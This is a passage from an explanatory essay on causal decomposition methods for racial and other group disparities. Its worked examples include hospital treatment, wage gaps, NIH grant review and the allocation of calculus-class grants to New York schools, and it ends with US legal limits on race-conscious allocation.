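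Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) developed the method in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* from VanderWeele and Robinson's earlier interpretation of race coefficients.

### Six points out of ten

Suppose 30% of patients in one group and 20% in another end up in hospital. 40% of the first group and 70% of the second get a treatment that lowers each patient's risk by 20 percentage points.

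Treating 40% of the first group lowers its rate by 8 points, from 38% to 30%. Treating 70%, the same share as in the second group, would lower it by 14 points, to 24%. Equal access would therefore remove 6 points of the 10-point gap. The other 4 points have some other cause, because with no treatment the rates would still be 38% in the first group and 34% in the second.

For the general formula, write A = 1 for the worse-off group, A = 0 for the better-off group, M for the target and X for the common causes of the target and the outcome. After equalisation, the worse-off group's rate is

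μ = Σ E[Y | A = 1, x, m] × P(m | A = 0) × P(x | A = 1)

where the sum runs over all values of x and m. The two results are then

Reduction: E[Y | A = 1] − μ

Remainder: μ − E[Y | A = 0]

Every outcome in μ comes from members of the worse-off group who did or did not get the treatment. The other group supplies only a treatment rate and a benchmark. Because the calculation doesn't involve changing anyone's group, Jackson and VanderWeele can leave open whether race has effects.

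They do need the effect of the target to be unconfounded within the worse-off group once the analyst has adjusted for X. This is the job of the causal graph, which has to show every back-door path between the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that doctors in the first group mostly treat the sickest patients:

| First group | Patients | Treated | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
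| Severely ill | 500 | 300 | 30% | 50% |
| Mildly ill | 500 | 100 | 6% | 26% |

The treatment still lowers everyone's risk by 20 points, and 30% of the group still end up in hospital. But the rate is 24% among treated patients and 34% among untreated patients, a difference of only 10 points. An analyst who ignored severity would conclude that equal access removes 3 points of the disparity, when it removes 6, and might recommend targeting a different cause.

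### Test scores and wages

Jackson and VanderWeele's own example uses a survey that has followed young Americans since 1979. By their early forties, the Black men in it earned about a third less per hour than the white men. The economist Roland Fryer had found that most of this gap disappeared after controlling for scores on a test the men took when they were young, the Armed Forces Qualification Test. But family circumstances in childhood could affect both the scores and the wages, and Fryer's comparison did not adjust for them. A simplified version of the graph is:

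```
history → race
history → childhood status
race → test score
race → wages
childhood status → test score
childhood status → wages
test score → wages
```

Giving Black men the same distribution of test scores as white men deletes both arrows into "test score". The arrow from childhood status to wages remains, so Black men from poor families would still be at a wage disadvantage because of their childhood status.

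Ordinary mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a mediator, would delete only the arrow from race to test score. It compares men with the same childhood status, so a Black boy from a poor family would get the scores of white boys from poor families, which may also be low. It also leaves out the part of the wage gap that comes from unequal childhoods.

| What becomes equal | Gap in log wages before | Gap after | Share removed |
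|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood status | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men of the same childhood status | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| Childhood status and test scores | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Years of schooling | 0.41 | 0.30 | 27% |

The fourth row gives the answer to the question that Fryer's analysis raised. With linear regressions, the reduction in that row has two parts. The first is the 0.19 that equal scores remove among men of the same childhood status. Equal childhoods would remove 0.11, and the published figures imply that roughly 70% of childhood status's effect on wages runs through test scores, so the second part is 0.08 and the total is 0.27.

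Repeating Fryer's comparison without adjusting for the recorded measures of childhood status gives 69%, so confounding by those measures mattered little. Sampling error matters more, because the remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10. Equal scores might therefore remove the whole gap or less than a fifth of it.

The contrast with years of schooling suggests that keeping pupils in school longer would reduce the disparity much less than improving what they learn. Jackson and VanderWeele think this may be because the racial gap was wider in scores (about one standard deviation) than in schooling (0.7 years). They mention changes to school funding as a possible way to raise scores, but the decomposition does not estimate what such changes would achieve.

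### The Oaxaca–Blinder method

Economists have decomposed gaps between groups since 1973 with the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The analyst fits a separate regression in each group, then multiplies each coefficient from one group by the difference between the two groups' averages for that variable. In the hospital example, the coefficient on treatment in the first group is −20 points and the difference in access is −0.3, so treatment "explains" 6 points. Economists often attribute the part of the gap that the recorded variables don't explain to discrimination.

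The answer matches the causal one here because the regression was right. If it left out severity, the coefficient would be −10 and the explained part 3 points. Jackson and VanderWeele show that the explained part equals the causal reduction when the regression has the correct form, it includes all the confounders of the target, and neither race nor an earlier target affects the confounders of a later one. Analysts tend to enter every available variable in the same way and report a contribution for each. The contribution reported for childhood status would usually differ from the effect of equalising childhoods, because the regression holds test scores fixed and so removes part of that effect.

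In *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a causal version of the linear method on simulated patients. It performed well for blood pressure itself but less well for the yes-or-no outcome of whether it was under control. They offer several alternatives that remain accurate when some of the analyst's models are wrong.

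### Deciding which differences are acceptable

A fair doctor treats patients differently if their medical needs differ. Doctors could give both groups the same access to treatment by handing it out at random, but they would then be ignoring those needs. The analyst therefore has to say which differences in treatment are acceptable before calculating the effect of removing the others.

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls a variable allowable if differences that arise from it are fair. Some variables are allowable for the outcome, and the analyst adjusts for them when measuring the disparity. Others are allowable only for the target of the imagined intervention, so the intervention may take them into account. The analyst uses non-allowable variables only to remove confounding.

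The choice of which variables are allowable can determine the whole result. Suppose that doctors treat 85% of insured patients and 10% of uninsured patients in both groups. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second have insurance, the treatment rates are 40% and 70%, as before. If insurance is allowable, the intervention gives patients in the first group the treatment rate of patients in the second group with the same insurance status. Those rates are already equal, so the reduction is zero. If insurance is non-allowable, the reduction is 6 points.

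If the variable were "severely ill" instead of "insured", the arithmetic would be the same, but zero would now be the sensible answer because the second group gets more treatment as a result of needing more. The analyst cannot use a statistical test to determine which of these cases calls for a correction.

Writing o for the outcome-allowable variables, t for those allowable only for the target and n for the rest, the worse-off group's rate after the intervention becomes

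Σ E[Y | A = 1, m, n, t, o] × P(m | A = 0, t, o) × P(n | A = 1, t, o) × P(t | A = 1, o) × P(o)

The second factor contains t and o but not n. Treatment may depend on a patient's diabetes, for example, but not on their education.

Jackson's example is high blood pressure, where the target is a doctor's decision to start or strengthen medication. Older methods make a choice about allowable variables too, although their users may not notice it:

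| Method | Adjusted for when measuring the gap | Allowed to guide treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Oaxaca–Blinder, linear regression | Nothing | Nothing |
| Oaxaca–Blinder, reweighting | Nothing | Everything |
| Ordinary mediation analysis | Everything | Everything |
| Jackson's proposal | Age and sex | Age, sex, blood pressure and diabetes |

"Everything" includes education and private insurance. In Jackson's proposal, these two are non-allowable.

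The choice of what to adjust for is partly practical. Black patients with high blood pressure tend to be younger than white ones, and control gets harder with age, so failing to adjust for age would hide part of the unfair difference. Diabetes is more common among Black patients, but clinics can respond to it with better care, and adjusting for it would excuse those that don't. The choice also depends on the purpose of the measurement. If a regulator ranks clinics by their disparities without allowing for how ill their patients are, clinics have a reason to avoid the most complicated cases.

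These judgments are similar to marking causal paths as fair or unfair in path-specific definitions of fairness. But here they determine which gap the analyst tries to close, and they don't restrict what the agency does about it. An agency could still abuse them to make a disparity look small by declaring education and income allowable for the outcome, but it would have to do so openly.

*Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) estimates that about 71% of the gender pay gap in western Germany would disappear if women had the same job characteristics and work experience as men of the same age and education. This figure depends on the choice to compare women with men of the same education, which leaves in place pay differences that arise from differences in education. The estimate is also for changing job characteristics and work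 experience together, so an employer or a government cannot use it to decide which of them to work on.

### A strong cause with a small gap

Jackson and colleagues applied the method to about 25,000 patients with high blood pressure at Johns Hopkins clinics between 2018 and 2022. Six months after a visit, 53% of Black patients and 48% of white patients had uncontrolled blood pressure. After adjustment for age and sex, the gap was 5.5 percentage points. Among patients with similar medical needs, doctors had strengthened medication less often for Black patients than for white patients, by 1.9 percentage points.

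Closing that gap in medication would barely change the gap in blood pressure. Even if stronger medication had prevented uncontrolled blood pressure in 20 of every 100 patients who received it, the 1.9-point difference in who received it could account for only about 0.4 points of the gap. Jackson and colleagues conclude that this health system should not expect equalising these decisions to narrow the gap much.

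A negative result like this can keep an agency from funding the wrong programme, but it is easy to misread. Medication may be very effective and still be a poor target for reducing the disparity, because the groups already receive almost the same amount of it. The clinics could also do more than equalise treatment. They could strengthen it for everyone, or follow up Black patients more closely than white ones, but the decomposition does not estimate the effect of either change.

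### The NIH study and a target next to the outcome

In the NIH study described earlier, Prakash and colleagues compared several possible targets for closing the roughly 12-point gap in discussion rates. The data contain every submission from Black applicants (22% of the applicants) and a sample of submissions from white applicants (78%).

Their graph places three sets of variables between race and discussion. One covers the applicant and the proposal, including career stage and whether the proposal is a resubmission. Another covers the review group and part of NIH that handled the proposal. The last is the preliminary impact score, an overall mark from 1 (best) to 9 that the assigned reviewers give before the panel meets.

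Only equal preliminary scores would close the gap. Career stage, resubmissions and the choice of review group made little difference, even though white applicants were 15.7 percentage points more likely to be experienced investigators. Applicants' characteristics come before the score in the graph, so if the graph is right, differences in experience are not the main reason Black applicants get worse scores.

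The finding about the scores is much less useful because the scores largely decide which proposals the panels drop, although any panel member without a conflict of interest can rescue a proposal. Equalising the scores would therefore come close to equalising the outcome. Similarly, a court could explain nearly all of a racial gap in jailings for missed hearings by a gap in arrest warrants and be no closer to knowing whether to send reminders, provide transport or issue fewer warrants.

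A general weakness of ranking targets by the share of a disparity they remove is that a variable just before the outcome tends to come first, because it carries the effects of everything that acts through it. The causes an agency could act on are further back, and each accounts for less of the disparity.

Two experiments tested why the scores differ by race and got different results. In one, reviewers scored 1,200 proposals, 400 from Black applicants and 800 from white applicants. Removing the applicants' names halved the difference in average scores between the two groups. In the other, researchers put different names on otherwise identical proposals to suggest different races, and found little or no difference in scores. The results may differ because removing a name also hides a scientist's reputation, whereas the second experiment varied only the race that the name suggested. If so, NIH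 could narrow the gap by hiding applicants' identities, even if reviewers do not respond to race itself.

Other researchers have linked about half of the racial gap in NIH funding to differences in applicants' publication records. Prakash and colleagues had no data on publications or co-author networks, so they could not test either as a target.

### Testing a reform before the data exist

Prakash and colleagues also used the method to examine a reform of NIH peer review. Until January 2025, reviewers gave the investigator and the research environment separate scores from 1 to 9. They now make one yes-or-no judgment about whether both are adequate, partly because NIH hoped to reduce the influence of reputation.

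No data from the new system were available, so the researchers converted the old marks. Marks at or better than a cutoff became a 1, which usually leads to discussion, and worse marks became a 5, which rarely does. They then considered two accounts of how reviewers reach an overall score. In one, reviewers judge all the criteria in parallel, as NIH's documents describe. In the other, reviewers first form an overall impression that depends partly on who the applicant is, then choose a mark for the research plan.

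If reviewers judge in parallel, the conversion hardly changes the racial gap. If they work backwards, the result depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 2 for the investigator would produce the widest gap, because most white applicants had marks of 1 or 2 and far fewer Black applicants did. The yes-or-no judgment would then remove the difference between a 1 and a 2 but make the difference between a 2 and a 3 much more important. At a cutoff of 3, which best fits past discussion rates, neither account predicts a substantial change.

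The calculation assumes that reviewers would form the same opinions as before and only report them differently. But NIH wanted the reform to change how much attention reviewers pay to reputation. If it succeeds, the old marks will poorly predict the new judgments, and the modularity assumption will fail for the judgments the reform was meant to change. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the arithmetic of the new form than about the reform as a whole.

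### When treatment goes to the people who need it

The 6-point figure in the hospital example depended on the treatment helping everyone equally. Yu and Elwert (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* that when effects vary, equalising by random draw changes how many people in the worse-off group get the treatment and also discards any knowledge used to choose who gets it.

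Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients in the first group have an 80% risk without treatment and a 30% risk with it. The other 600 have a 30% risk either way. The average effect is still 20 points. Doctors recognise the 400 and treat only them, so 30% of the group end up in hospital, as before. If doctors instead treat 70% of the group, chosen at random, 120 of the 400 will go without treatment and the group's rate will rise to 36%. Someone who assumed that treatment had the same effect on every patient would have predicted a fall to 24%.

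Let p1 and p0 be the shares of the worse-off and better-off groups that get the treatment, and t1 and t0 the average benefit in each. C1 and C0 are the covariances between getting the treatment and benefiting from it, which are positive when treatment goes to those who gain most. Random equalisation then reduces the disparity by

t1 × (p0 − p1) − C1

In the example, treating the right 400 people prevents 200 hospital stays, while treating a random 400 would prevent 80. The difference is 120 per 1,000, so C1 is 12 points and the formula gives 20 × 0.3 − 12 = −6. Random equalisation would appear to change the disparity even if both groups had the same access to treatment.

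Yu and Elwert divide the disparity into four parts instead:

B + t1 × (p0 − p1) + p0 × (t0 − t1) + (C0 − C1)

B is the gap that would exist if nobody had the treatment. The other terms reflect differences between the groups in how many people get the treatment, how much it helps on average, and how well it reaches the people it helps most. If the treatment helps everyone in the second group by 20 points, the four terms are 16, 6, 0 and −12, which add up to a gap of 10.

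They applied this to college graduation and income, comparing people whose parents were in the top and bottom 40% by income. As adults, the two groups were 21 percentiles apart in the income distribution. By age 29, 34% of those with richer parents had graduated from college, compared with 9% of those with poorer parents.

- The difference in graduation rates accounted for about 15% of the income gap.
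- Differences in who graduated reduced the gap by about 7%, because graduates from poorer families tended to be those who gained most from a degree. This estimate was not statistically significant in the version that used conventional regressions.
- Nearly 90% of the gap would remain if nobody had a degree.

Among people with similar scores on the Armed Forces test, the difference in graduation rates accounted for only 3% to 6% of the gap. Yu and Elwert used the same survey and test as Jackson and VanderWeele. Jackson and VanderWeele treated unequal scores as the problem to solve, while in this second calculation, unequal scores count as an acceptable reason for unequal graduation. Both approaches are legitimate, but a government that read only the smaller figure could wrongly conclude that education hardly matters.

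The four-part version better describes how a disparity arises, but it does not always predict what a programme would do. In the hospital example, the difference in access contributes 6 points, but this is the gain from extra places if the clinic first reassigned treatment at random within each group, which no clinic would do. A real clinic with 300 extra places would probably keep treating the 400 patients who benefit and give the new places to people who would not, leaving the rate at 30%. To predict this, an analyst has to estimate how much the people who would get the new places would benefit.

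Jackson's allowable variables solve part of the problem. If the file records what doctors look at, the draw can be made among equally ill patients, and the intervention keeps most of the doctors' targeting. Yu and Elwert note that random equalisation still mixes the two mechanisms within each level of the allowable variables, so the problem remains when doctors use information that the file doesn't record.

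### Equal access at which level

Several policies would make access to treatment equal, and an analyst has to choose one. Lundberg (2024), in *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, makes this choice part of the question. A gap-closing estimand is how much of the gap would close if we assigned the treatment by a specified rule. Like Jackson and VanderWeele, Lundberg treats race as a category for comparing people, not as the cause. *Concepts in detail*, a guide to Lundberg's software, warns that the program cannot choose which variables to adjust for and refers users to causal graphs to choose them.

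With two groups of equal size and a treatment that lowers everyone's risk by 20 points, the rules compare as follows:

| Who gets the treatment | First group's rate | Second group's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70%, as now | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 70% of each group | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| 55% of each group | 27% | 23% | 4 points |
| Everyone | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| Nobody | 38% | 34% | 4 points |

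All four equal rules reduce the gap by the same 6 points, including the one that withdraws the treatment from everyone. An agency that looked only at the gap would have no reason to prefer treating everyone to treating no one, so it also needs to look at each group's rate.

Lundberg (2025) warns about scale in a study of how occupational segregation affects a racial gap in health. The calculation estimates what would happen if particular workers were assigned to different jobs in the society that exists now, not in a society without segregation, where the jobs themselves might be different. The same caution applies to the hospital example. Raising the first group's access from 40% to 70% is easy to calculate, but if the clinics have no spare staff, every extra patient they treat takes a place from someone else.

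## Allocating a limited intervention

An agency that has found a cause worth changing can rarely afford to change it everywhere. Suppose the US Department of Education hopes that calculus classes will lead more students to take the SAT or ACT, the college entrance exams, but can pay for teachers at only some of New York City's high schools. It then has to choose which schools get them.

Two groups of researchers have worked through this imaginary problem with real data on the city's schools, using methods that select different schools. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, look for the schools where intervening would most increase total exam-taking, and cap how much any school benefits because of race. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, look for the schools where intervening would most reduce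 the measured gaps between racial groups.

### Classes shared between schools

Schools often let students from nearby schools take classes that their own school doesn't offer, so a grant to one school can help students at another. Kusner and colleagues draw the causes of exam-taking at each school roughly like this:

```
grant → calculus class → exam-taking
grant to a nearby school → calculus class there → exam-taking
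advanced courses, here or nearby → exam-taking
counsellors → exam-taking
racial composition → exam-taking
```

"Nearby" means the five closest schools. Because of these spillovers, the department can't just fund the schools that would each gain the most on their own. Suppose two neighbouring schools would each produce 10 more exam-takers if funded alone, but only 12 between them if both were funded, because their students can share a class. A school across the city would produce 8. With two grants, the best choice is one of the neighbours and the distant school, for a total of 18.

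For each school, the model predicts

exam-taking = α × calculus + β × advanced courses + γ × counsellors + θ

where "calculus" is larger the closer the school is to a funded class. Only the closest funded class counts. The four coefficients depend on the school's racial composition, so the same class can have a larger predicted effect at one school than at another.

Write z_i = 1 if school i gets a grant and 0 if it doesn't, and Y_i(z) for the share of its students who would take the exams under the whole list of grants z. With a budget of 25 grants, the department's problem is to

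maximise Σ E[Y_i(z)], subject to Σ z_i ≤ 25

There are about 10^38 ways to choose 25 schools out of the 345 in the data. Kusner and colleagues rewrite the problem so that standard optimisation software can find the best choice without trying them all. The published version of the work, *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019), reports that this took less than five minutes.

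The sum of schools' percentages doesn't account for how many students each school has. A grant that raised exam-taking by 5 percentage points at a school with 200 students would therefore rank above one that raised it by 4 points at a school with 2,000, even though the first would add 10 exam-takers and the second 80. To count every student equally, a department would weight each school's percentage by its enrolment.

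### Why the largest total can favour the advantaged group

Maximising a total sounds neutral between groups, but it sends help to whoever can turn it into the largest gain, and discrimination can affect who that is. Kusner and colleagues show this with a housing subsidy. A city can help one of two people move to a neighbourhood with good transport. Each person's income over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars, is

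Y = X + 100 × Z + 50 × Z × (1 if in the majority group) + U

Here X is the person's professional qualifications, Z is 1 if they get the subsidy, and U is random variation that averages zero. Moving raises anyone's income by $100,000, but employers in the new neighbourhood might favour the majority group, so its members gain another $50,000.

Subsidising the majority-group member adds $150,000 to the total, while subsidising the minority-group member adds $100,000, so the city picks the majority-group member. It would do so even if the minority-group member were far better qualified, because the total includes both people's qualifications, X, whoever moves.

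Spillovers can make the outcome worse for the person left behind. In an extended version, when a majority-group member moves away, a neighbour who stays loses $10,000 in income, perhaps because property prices fall. The total gain is then $140,000, which is still more than $100,000.

Kusner and colleagues respond with a cap. For every person i, and every other group a' that the person might have belonged to, they require

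E[Y_i(a_i, z)] − E[Y_i(a', z)] < τ

The left side is the person's expected outcome under the allocation minus what it would have been if they had belonged to the other group. The idea comes from counterfactual fairness, which restricts predictions, but this constraint limits real-world outcomes. In the housing example, $50,000 of the majority-group member's expected outcome after moving would be due to group membership. Any cap of $50,000 or less rules that allocation out, so the other person gets the subsidy and the total gain falls from $150,000 to $100,000.

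The cap limits differences in only one direction. Limiting them in both would also block help to people who would have gained even more as members of the majority, who are the people the method is meant to help.

### How the cap changes the 25 grants

An example with invented numbers shows how the cap works for schools. Suppose a calculus class raises exam-taking by 2 points at an all-Black school, 3 at an all-Hispanic school and 8 at an all-white school, and that race affects nothing else. A school that is half white and half Hispanic would gain 5.5 points. The published method compares each school with versions of itself in which every student belongs to one race. This school's largest advantage is over its all-Black version, at 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 points.

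A cap of 3 points would exclude the mixed school and the all-white school, whose advantage is 6 points. The all-Hispanic school, with an advantage of 1 point, could still get a grant. Raising the cap to 4 would let in the mixed school, and raising it above 6 would let in the all-white school too. With a cap above 6, the department would give every grant to all-white schools if there were enough of them, because it wants the largest total.

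The results for New York follow a similar pattern:

| Cap | 2018 preprint | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tight (4.6 points in 2018, 3.4 in 2019) | Majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools | Majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools |
| Looser (8.4 points in 2018, 9.7 in 2019) | More majority-white schools, fewer majority-Black ones | More majority-white schools, fewer majority-Hispanic ones |
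| None | All 25 grants to majority-white schools | 23 of 25 grants to majority-white schools |

As the cap loosens, the number of grants to majority-Hispanic schools rises and then falls. The preprint and the published paper use the same 345 schools, but their results differ on whether Black or Hispanic students lose classes when majority-white schools gain grants. The preprint labels each school by its largest racial group, while the published paper uses the proportions of Black, Hispanic and white students. This change in coding may explain the different results.

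Kusner and colleagues suggest trying a range of caps and reporting how much each one reduces the total benefit. They leave the choice of cap to the department.

The experiment also assumes that no school has a calculus class yet, so the method could assign a grant to a school that already offers one. The coefficients come from existing differences between schools, and the graph has no variable for family income. Wealthier families may both attract calculus teachers and send more children to the exams, which would make the classes look more effective than they are.

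Even with better data, the cap can rule out an allocation that would close the measured gap. Suppose exam-taking is 40% at majority-white schools and 30% elsewhere, the 10-point difference is entirely an effect of race, and a calculus class adds 10 points at any school. The advantage of a majority-white school then stays at 10 points whatever the department does, so no allocation satisfies a cap of 10 points or less. Kusner and colleagues discuss a case like this and attribute the problem to an ineffective intervention, one that can't change how much race matters. But the department could close the measured gap completely by funding only the schools at 30%.

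### Race as a way of dividing people

Bynum and colleagues start from the measured gap. Their problem, which they call impact remediation, has three parts: an existing disparity that people consider unfair, an intervention that could reduce it, and a set of places where the intervention could happen. They divide the same students both by school, where the department intervenes, and by racial group, which it uses to judge the result.

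This changes the graph. Race is no longer a variable with an arrow to exam-taking. Each school has a separate outcome for each group instead:

```
calculus class → exam-taking among Black students
calculus class → exam-taking among Hispanic students
calculus class → exam-taking among white students
```

Counsellors and advanced courses have the same sets of arrows in the causal graph, which still takes classes at nearby schools into account. The method needs to assume only that a racial group consists of people, who may or may not have anything else in common.

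Let μ_k(z) be the share of all students in group k who would take the exams under the grants z. The method chooses the grants that minimise

δ(z) = Σ |μ_k(z) − μ_k'(z)|

where the sum runs over pairs of groups. A department could add a no-harm rule, under which no group's share may fall below what it would be without any grants.

A smaller example shows which choices score well under this objective. An employer wants more women among its job applicants and can pay for one booth at a university careers fair. The figures come from Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich's lecture slides (2023), *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality + Counterfactuals for the Future*, which give 175 women and 250 men at two universities. The last column follows from those figures.

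| Booth | Women who apply | Men who apply | Gap | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 16.0% | 8.1 points | 54 |
| University 1 | 15.7% | 24.0% | 8.3 points | 88 |
| University 2 | 15.0% | 21.0% | 6.0 points | 79 |

The method picks University 2 because the gap is smallest there. Yet a booth at University 1 would bring in more men and slightly more women than one at University 2. The gap at University 2 is smaller only because men gain less from that booth. A no-harm rule would not change the choice, since either booth leaves both groups better off than no booth.

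An employer with a fixed number of jobs might still prefer University 2, because each woman competes with the men who apply, so the proportions matter as well as the totals. But one student's decision to sit a college entrance exam doesn't take a place from another, so it is harder to see why anyone should accept fewer exam-takers in both groups to get a smaller gap.

### One hundred grants

For the New York problem, Bynum and colleagues collected data on 490 public schools in 2017–18, including exam-taking for seven racial groups. About 25% of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students took the exams, compared with about 40% of Asian students. The researchers assumed the department had 100 grants to award and, unlike Kusner and colleagues, accounted for the calculus classes that schools already had.

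They compared their method, with and without a no-harm rule, to the earlier method under the tightest cap that any allocation could satisfy. The table shows the predicted percentage change in the number of students who take the exams.

| | Smallest gap | Smallest gap with no-harm rule | Largest total with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.76% | +1.78% | +1.20% |
| Hispanic | +0.24% | +0.54% | +0.69% |
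| White | +0.42% | +0.74% | +1.46% |
| Asian | +0.10% | +0.11% | +0.63% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | +0.16% | +1.02% | +1.61% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | +5.26% | +5.56% | +3.50% |
| Two or more races | −1.35% | 0 | +0.43% |
| All students | +0.66% | +0.85% | +0.95% |
| Disparity (1.429 without grants) | 1.386 | 1.394 | 1.435 |

The earlier method produces the largest total gain but slightly widens the disparity. Removing its cap raises the total gain only to 0.97% and leaves the disparity at 1.435. With the no-harm rule, the newer method narrows the disparity and achieves about 87% of that maximum gain, compared with about two-thirds without the rule.

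The no-harm rule seems worthwhile because it raises the disparity by only 0.008 and all seven groups do better with it than without it. A department that minimised the disparity alone would therefore choose a worse allocation for every group, including the Black and American Indian students it most wanted to help.

The loss for students of two or more races is strange, because it is hard to see how a new calculus class would stop anyone from taking an entrance exam. In this model, a grant can lower a group's predicted rate only if the regression has estimated a negative effect of calculus on that group. That estimate could reflect a real effect, noise or confounding. Bynum and colleagues say that understanding it would require a full analysis of the model. An optimiser makes such errors more serious because it searches for allocations that reduce the gap, and it can do so by lowering a better-off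 group's rate as well as by raising a worse-off group's rate.

The predicted changes are small even if the model is right. A 1.78% rise takes a group from 25% to about 25.4%. If each of the 21 pairs of groups counts once in the disparity, the average gap between two groups falls from 6.8 percentage points to 6.6. The earlier method's increase in disparity, from 1.429 to 1.435, is smaller still. Bynum and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures and leave a thorough sensitivity analysis to later work, so nobody can tell whether a slightly different model would rank the methods in the same order.

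The comparison also puts the earlier method at a disadvantage. The tightest feasible cap was 0.567, or about 57 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points in the 2019 experiment, so it ruled out very little. One likely reason is that the cap now compares each school with hypothetical versions of itself in which all students belong to one of seven groups. Few real schools provide data that would help a regression predict outcomes at a school where, for example, every student is Native Hawaiian. The result shows that the cap did not work on these data, but it does not show that a meaningful cap would have widened the disparity.

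Both groups of researchers chose the problem to demonstrate a method, and neither hired any teachers. Bynum and colleagues also describe exam-taking as an incomplete measure of access to college. The experiments do show that the choice of objective can change where the money goes. With the same schools, budget and intervention, changing the aim from raising the total to narrowing the gap roughly halved white students' predicted gain and increased Black students' predicted gain by about half.

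### Does removing the arrow answer the objection?

Bynum and colleagues say in their slides that we don't need to settle the philosophical debate about race to reduce existing disparities. They avoid most of that debate by dropping the cap. Their method estimates how a calculus class would affect the students in each group, not how a school would do if its students were of another race.

The calculation still uses race, because the regression predicts the effect of a class on Black students at a given school from the racial composition of the whole school. Bynum and colleagues call this relationship "purely associational", meaning they don't claim composition causes anything.

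That is a reasonable defence. Suppose calculus raises exam-taking among Black students by 2 points at schools where most students are Black and by 6 points at schools where few are. The department can use both figures to choose schools without knowing whether the difference comes from class size, teaching, family income or something else. It would be wrong only to conclude that moving students between schools would turn a 2-point effect into a 6-point one.

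The defence holds only if the schools' composition stays the same after the grants. If a new calculus class attracts families from elsewhere, the effects estimated under the old composition may no longer apply.

The same defence would apply to most of the earlier method, because its objective also predicts the effect of a class at each school's actual composition. Only the cap needs a counterfactual about race. A department that accepted Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection could drop the cap and keep everything else, but it would then again send nearly all the grants to majority-white schools.

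Bynum and colleagues' own limit on the features in a graph creates a harder problem. They accept that some features may be part of what race is, but they allow at most one such feature in a graph, because two parts of the same category can't be separate causes. They write that the method could not proceed if a graph contained more.

The researchers' graph includes calculus classes, other advanced courses and counsellors. Someone who thinks that unequal schooling is part of what race means in the United States might count all three as parts of race. That person could not use the graph under the researchers' own rule. The department must therefore still decide which features are parts of race, even though the graph no longer includes race. A randomised trial of the classes would avoid that decision, as with the evening maths class described earlier.

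### Choosing what to aim for

With either method, a department must choose its own aim. Bynum and colleagues list several possible aims, which can conflict, as in the careers fair example. An employer would choose University 1 to get the most applicants or to maximize the application rate in the group that applies least, but University 2 to minimize the gap between groups.

Another aim is to bring every group up to a minimum level κ and ignore any gaps above it. The department would then minimise

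Σ max(κ − μ_k(z), 0)

which adds up how far each group falls short. If the minimum is 15%, either booth is enough for the employer. If it is 15.5%, only University 1 will do. This aim never rewards lowering a better-off group's rate, but someone has to choose the minimum. A department can also turn the problem around and ask how many grants it would need to bring every group up to that level.

The choice of schools also depends on how students are grouped. When Bynum and colleagues divided students into 14 groups by race and gender, instead of seven by race alone, the method chose a noticeably different set of schools, and the newly chosen schools had more girls. Every group counts equally in the disparity, whatever its size. A gain for American Indian students, a very small group in New York, can therefore reduce the disparity as much as the same gain for Hispanic students, who are far more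 numerous. A department may want this, even though it would help far fewer people.

Anyone setting a no-harm rule also has to choose the level at which it applies. The rule in the New York experiment protects each racial group citywide, so Hispanic students at one school could be worse off as long as Hispanic students elsewhere gained enough to make up for it. Bynum and colleagues offer a stricter version that protects each group at each school, which would leave the department with fewer allocations to choose from. Both versions protect people only from harms that the model predicts.

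### When US law lets an agency consider race

A public agency in the United States would face legal limits on using either method. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities. It applied strict scrutiny, which allows a government to classify people by race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that courts had generally rejected the use of race outside admissions even before that ruling. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act extends the same limits to organisations that receive federal money, and victims of racial discrimination by those organisations can sue.

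Both methods use a school's racial composition to predict what a grant would achieve, so the department could fund one school and refuse another that differed only in its students' race. The cap and the gap objective also use race to decide which results count as better. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to either method.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, quotes the Court's complaints that the universities' programmes lacked "sufficiently focused and measurable objectives" and "meaningful end points". An allocation that minimises a stated gap has a measurable objective and could end when the gap closes. But these features would not show that closing the gap is a compelling interest, or that the department had to use race to do it.

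The federal government has since taken a stricter line. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the Justice Department concluded in December 2025 that most of the race-based Education Department programmes it reviewed were unconstitutional. Another firm, Nelson Mullins, reports that in 2026 the Education Department told schools that considering racial impact in student discipline is itself discrimination, except in very rare cases. The same reasoning would count against any objective that minimises a racial gap. These are the departments' views, not court rulings. Higher Ed Dive reports that a court blocked an earlier Education Department letter on diversity programmes, but that the department still continued to act against such programmes under Title VI.

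A current lawsuit concerns a programme that allocates teachers partly by race. Los Angeles gives extra support to schools in areas where more than 70% of resident students are not white. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America's Complaint in Intervention for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), these schools have about 5.5 fewer students per teacher than comparable schools, and students living in those areas get priority points when applying to the district's specialised magnet schools. Education Week (2026) reports that the conservative 1776 Project Foundation sued in January 2026 and the Justice Department asked to join the next month.

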